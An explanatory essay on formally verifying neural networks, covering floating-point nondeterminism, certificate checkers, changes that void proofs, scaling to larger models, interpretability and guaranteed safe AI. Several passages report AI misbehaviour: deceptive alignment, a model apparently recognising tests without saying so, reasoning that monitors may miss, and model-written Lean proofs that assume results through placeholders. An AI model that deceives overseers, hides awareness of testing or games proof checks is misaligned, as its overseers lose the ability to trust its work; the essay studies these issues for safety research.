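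Murray built a certifier on a similar bound that holds for any order of addition. It rejected every certificate known to be false. Accounting for rounding in the network reduced the share of images it certified from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent for the digit classifier, and from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent for a classifier of colour photographs. Measuring the actual errors with a more precise copy of the network raised the photograph classifier's share to 32.95 per cent.

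This bound assumes that the hardware rounds each operation as the floating-point standard requires. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs depart from the standard in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

Another approach is to require a margin between the top two logits. The top token stays the same if its lead is more than twice the most that changing the order of addition can move any logit. An enumeration could record the lead at every step, and if every lead were large enough, its result would hold for every order of addition.

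Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two logits by no more than 0.375 in 99.9 per cent of bfloat16 cases, and they doubled this to set a margin of 0.75. In their sample of ordinary text, the gap was less than 0.5 at 32 per cent of positions and less than 1 at 52 per cent, so many gaps would be smaller than the margin. A checker could follow both tokens after each near-tie and confirm that neither path leads to the forbidden string, but the number of paths could double each time. A proof would also need a guaranteed limit on the change, because 0.375 is only a measurement, and one case in a thousand exceeds it.

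Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained models to have larger margins. This reduced the share of answers that differed between single and batched runs from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Answers could still change at near-ties.

Operators can also fix the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say such routines cut speed by about half. They suggest float32 as an alternative, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. However, a test that shows no changes with float32 does not prove that none can occur.

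*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Under these conditions the program is a fixed function again, and an enumeration remains valid. A proof based on bounds would also have to calculate those bounds in the same order and precision as the program.

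Adding integers gives the same result in any order if the program handles overflow consistently. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converted Qwen2.5-0.5B to integers and obtained identical outputs on two types of processor. A model with 107 billion parameters also gave the same output when split across three machines as on one.

The integer version is no faster than ordinary inference, and it computes a slightly different function. The integer and floating-point versions had the same top token at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. A proof would therefore have to be about the integer version, and the operator would have to run that version.

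### Certificates that a machine can check

Even if a verifier has bugs, a simpler program can catch a wrong result by checking the verifier's certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate from the verifier Marabou as a tree. Each branch splits a problem into cases, and each leaf lists multipliers for the linear constraints in that case. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up produces an obvious contradiction.

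For example, in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, a counterexample with only the first neuron on would have to satisfy y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1. Adding the first two gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the third, so every multiplier is 1. The checker confirms that each case has such a contradiction and that the cases cover every possibility. These certificates can be very large, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

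The checker must be reliable too. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof that its core is correct. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a standard format, so that people can use independent checkers.

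*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and checks bounds against that definition. On 30 problems about handwritten digits, the Lean checker confirmed 6 properties, while an outside verifier reported 13 without a Lean check. Even the 6 depend on Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, which its proof system cannot reason about. TorchLean also has an exact model of float32, but one stage of a search for a safe controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with 0.015 seconds in standard software.

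| System | What the machine checks | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's built-in checker | the tree of cases and each contradiction | the checker's code and its floating-point arithmetic |
| The Imandra checker | the same, in exact arithmetic | Imandra, and the translation of the network into constraints |
| TorchLean | bounds on a network defined in Lean | Lean, its floating-point numbers, the export of the network and the GPU routines |
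| Murray's certifier | the theory, in the proof assistant Rocq | about 2,000 lines of Python, some standard facts about matrices, and the hardware's rounding |

None of these systems checks that the formal statement expresses what its author meant. A reader of a Lean proof also has to look for added axioms and for a few commands that can bypass Lean's checks, according to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which uses Lean to check an AI model's solutions to open mathematical problems.

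The formal statement about a neural network includes its weights and every operation, so these must match the program in use. George and colleagues warn that some export tools record only the operations from one run and can miss other branches of the program. If the formal statement has the wrong attention mask, the certificate can be valid but apply to a different network from the one in use.

### Changes that void a certificate

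A proof applies to particular weights, inputs and rules for running the model. If any of these change, the property may still be true, but someone has to prove it again or show that the change cannot affect it.

| Change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | the weights | Qwen3-8B leaked none of eight secrets after one level of refusal training, but two after the next |
| Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits | the weights | a threshold of 0.04 meets a limit of 0.05, but becomes 0.0625 when rounded to the nearest sixteenth |
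| A new tokenizer | the tokens that represent each text | a table of blocked tokens no longer matches the vocabulary |
| Another decoding setting | the choice of each token | plain sampling gives every token some probability |
| A longer context or output | the prompts and the number of steps | the forbidden string appears after the old length limit |
| Added tools or memory | the text that reaches the model | a search result adds words outside the declared domain |
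| New hardware, software or batch size | the order of addition and the rounding | one of Feng and Stiller's pairs leaks only when batched |

Some proofs hold under more of these changes than others. A mask that bans "cat" works with any weights, so fine-tuning and quantization don't affect it. A new tokenizer does affect it, because the program must recalculate which tokens to block.

Somani identified the exact prompts and frozen weights with cryptographic hashes, short codes that almost certainly change if the data changes. An operator could also hash the tokenizer, decoding settings and software, and refuse to run the model if any hash differed. These hashes would not detect new text that tools or memory add to the prompt, since the files would stay the same. To catch that text, the operator would also need a wrapper like the one Feng and Stiller describe, which runs the model only on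 prompts in the declared domain.

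## What a verified small model tells us about a larger one

A proof that depends on a small model's weights does not cover a larger model, because the larger model has different weights. Even two networks of the same shape, built for the same task, need separate proofs. For example, ARC's hand-built ten-parameter network always finds the smaller of two numbers, but the trained one sometimes fails. A proof that never uses the weights, such as the one about multiplying every input by a positive number, covers networks of any size. But because it ignores the weights, it establishes very little about what any of those networks has learned.

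Other parts of the work might still be useful for larger models: the proof method, the explanation of how the small network works, and any evidence that the method still works as networks get larger.

### Methods and what they cost

The same program can often handle a larger network. Bound propagation applies the same layer-by-layer rules to a tiny network and a 138-million-parameter image classifier. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the software testing library Hypothesis argues that model weights are "just completely intractable to reason about", even for a model with a few billion parameters. That is fair for methods that use the weights, but not for enumeration, which Feng and Stiller applied to a model with 32 billion parameters.

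How much computation a proof takes depends on which part of the model grows. If the vocabulary in Gross and colleagues' cubic proof grew from 64 numbers to GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, it would be 785 times as large, and the proof would take about 480 million times as many operations, or roughly 10¹⁶ in total. A modern GPU could do that in minutes.

A second attention layer would be a much bigger problem, because it would require a new argument and not just faster computers. The cubic proof relies on each position adding a separate term to the result, which is no longer true once a second layer reads vectors that already mix several tokens. Bounds also become looser as models get deeper and prompts get longer.

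We need results at several sizes, because success at one size does not show what will happen at the next. AlgZoo provides a few. ARC's researchers fully explained the network with 10 parameters, roughly matched sampling on the one with 32, and failed on the one with 432.

A method can also scale to wider networks without extending to trained ones. ARC's algorithm for random networks has a larger advantage over sampling when the networks are wider. But Hilton compares ARC's overall goal to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and training is the inductive step. The base case doesn't establish later cases until someone proves the inductive step, so success on random networks of any width is not evidence that the method works on trained ones.

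### Whether explanations carry over

An explanation of a small network might at least suggest what to look for in a larger one. Interpretability researchers have relied on small and early models this way, and Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that doing so misled them.

Many neurons in those models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. People would then have to separate the concepts to understand the network. In 2023, researchers studying a one-layer language model gave its median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

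In Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, by contrast, about 90 per cent of the units examined had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and to the design of one image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after the design was improved, with no change in the model's size or training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. If this is right, discouraging results on a small model, like encouraging ones, may not carry over to a larger one.

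Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weight we give to a neuron's weaker activity. But other work supports part of the hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

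However, interpreting a model's neurons does not prove that it can never produce a given output. To rule out the token "John", we would need a limit on how much this neuron and all the others can raise the token's logit on any prompt in the domain, and labeling a neuron does not give us that limit. ARC's researchers can describe five of the sixteen neurons in the 432-parameter network but still cannot estimate the network's accuracy.

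Checking parts separately can also miss the behaviour that matters most, such as what Winer calls deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, since deception would depend on how neurons interact. Someone who examines a model one neuron at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that the model is not deceptive. To avoid this, Winer wants to divide models into parts that are simple and cannot coordinate with one another.

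### Behaviour that small models lack

The specification for a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers fits on one line. Nobody has written a specification for most of what a chatbot does, so we could not verify that behavior even if proofs took no effort.

Some behaviours may not appear in small models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe its internal vectors in words and another to reconstruct the vectors from the descriptions. Using this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. A network that reads two numbers has no information that could distinguish a test from real use, so working on such networks gives researchers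 no practice with this problem.

Proofs handle the problem better than tests in one respect, because a proof covers every prompt in the domain, whether or not it looks like a test. But the domain has to include the prompts that people use in practice. If all 4,096 prompts in a grammar look artificial, a model could keep a secret on every one of them and reveal it in an ordinary conversation, and the proof would still be correct.

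### What failures on small models show

Small models are useful for discovering that an explanation is wrong. Somani found that one was wrong when a solver produced a three-token counterexample.

Without such checks, a mistaken explanation can last for years. In 2020, Cammarata and others published a circuit from InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. People could have refuted the original claim sooner if it had been stated precisely enough for a program to check.

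ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks that the tiny AlgZoo networks do, so ARC considers understanding those networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model.

This argument is incomplete because a language model that finds the second-largest number probably uses a different mechanism. It also has far more neurons, which could make the mechanism simpler. ARC's hand-built 22-neuron network is easy to explain, while the trained 16-neuron one is not. So the language model's mechanism might be easier to understand than the AlgZoo network's.

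But a full explanation of a language model would also have to cover every other mechanism and how they interact. A method that can't account for sixteen neurons is unlikely to do that, so the failure at 432 parameters is evidence that current methods can't fully explain large models. It is much weaker evidence that we can't prove a particular property of a large model, since some properties of the small network are easy to prove.

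### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, wants to use explanations of neural networks to predict how they will behave in new situations, and then train them against those predictions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the plan depends mainly on two bets.

One bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this kind of belief the "no coincidence principle". For example, if simulated balls on a billiard table tend to collect on one side, people can eventually work out why, and their calculations then roughly agree with the simulation. We can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can calculate that rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks that neural networks are more complex than other computations but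 not different in kind, and that the bet is very likely to succeed.

The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them by hand. Training finds far more complex behaviours by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. Christiano hopes a similar search could find explanations for these behaviours, but gives this "less than 50-50" odds.

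Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because existing methods of alignment and control have a 20 to 30 per cent chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

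The AlgZoo results bear mainly on the second bet. The 432-parameter network may well have a good explanation that nobody has found. The failed attempts to find one relied mostly on people studying neurons, whereas Christiano is betting on an automated search. Even if both bets succeed, ARC would have an accurate estimate of how often a model fails, not a proof that it never does. ARC would also still need a specification. Winer lists "something to align to" among the missing ingredients, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world.

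Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Both teams were deciding where their effort would be most useful, so their decisions don't show that full explanation is impossible.

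### Proofs about a system and its world

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that cover a system's effects as well as its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the approach by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
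- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The claim that an aircraft never collides has this form, and the equations for how the aircraft move are its world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, we would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for that measure.

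They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. If we prove a policy safe relative to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. So the method can work with an imperfect model, but the model has to be extremely accurate if there are many steps.

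A further reply is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

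Critics doubt that the assumptions would be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, stresses that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software.

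Biological risks are even harder to model. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that people who use a chatbot over the internet can't check that a proof describes the system answering them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

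A commenter on Dickson's post objects that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require simulating a human body. The machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and people can prove that it does so correctly. That proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Guaranteeing that the machine never makes anything harmful would require the biology that Dickson describes. Banning a string from a language model's output differs from banning a meaning in a similar way.

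### Verifying the software around the model

Some researchers prefer to verify the software around a model, because ordinary software has explicit instructions and a small program can control a very large model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs about an AI agent's actions. Suppose a contract limits an agent's spending to $100 and the agent has already spent $70. Before it can pay another $25, it has to prove that 70 + 25 ≤ 100. Even an untrusted AI model can write the proof, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs.

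This kind of guarantee does carry over from a small model to a larger one, because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. But it covers only the actions that go through the checker and the rules written in the contract. For example, an agent can stay within its spending limit and still spend its last $25 on something harmful.

A more ambitious option, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to replace some networks, or important parts of them, with conventional programs that people can verify. AI would write these programs or extract them from trained networks. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. It also argues that restricting AI to tools would not be stable, because a user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action a robot should take next and sending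 the answer to the robot.

### AI that writes proofs

All these proposals would take less work if people didn't have to write the proofs, and AI can now write many of them. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) concerns an algorithm that learns finite automata. The researchers first tried models that invented library results and left gaps in proofs. In a later revision, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 added the correctness theorems for the finished algorithm, although the researchers wrote the core of the formal proof themselves. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), agents started from a textbook PDF and wrote the formal statements and substantial proofs in Lean.

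An AI prover could take over much of the human work that compact proofs require. Gross and colleagues devised their 102 proof strategies by studying the models themselves, and an AI prover might try many thousands. However, it cannot prove a claim in fewer steps than the shortest proof takes. If the shortest proof that a model never produces some token has 10³⁰ steps, no prover can write it out, and the complexity theorems make it likely that some exclusion claims have only proofs that are too long to write out. Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof for most claims about trained networks, so AI may still find much shorter proofs than people have.

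An AI prover also can't decide what people want to prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 44 model-written proofs that Lean had compiled. The audit rejected 19 of them because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proving it. A program can catch this by listing everything a proof assumes.

A wrong statement is harder to catch. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automated check of the translations' meaning rejected most of those that Lean had accepted. A similar mistake could make an exclusion proof worthless. If the domain D is mistakenly defined so that it contains no prompts, the claim "for every p in D, G(p) does not contain w" is true for every model, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

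Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling and specification. This is still largely true, although AI agents now draft formal statements and review each other's drafts.

Some work in 2026 applies AI provers to control systems and small networks. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes a certificate for a controller and writes Lean proofs of the conditions the certificate must meet. The software locks the theorem statement, the definitions and the controller, so the model can't make its task easier by changing what it has to prove. It also forbids placeholders and new axioms, and returns any compiler errors to the model for the next attempt. Someone still has to check that the locked statement is the right one.

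*Spec2Weights* (2026) concerns small networks whose weights a language model writes. Its certificates state the inputs and the arithmetic for which a network is exact. On other inputs the network can fail without warning, so the developer has to supply a guard that keeps them out. TorchLean, a system by George and colleagues, offers a way to connect such proofs to trained networks, because it defines the network in the same language as the proof. None of these projects has produced a proof that a trained language model never writes a given string.
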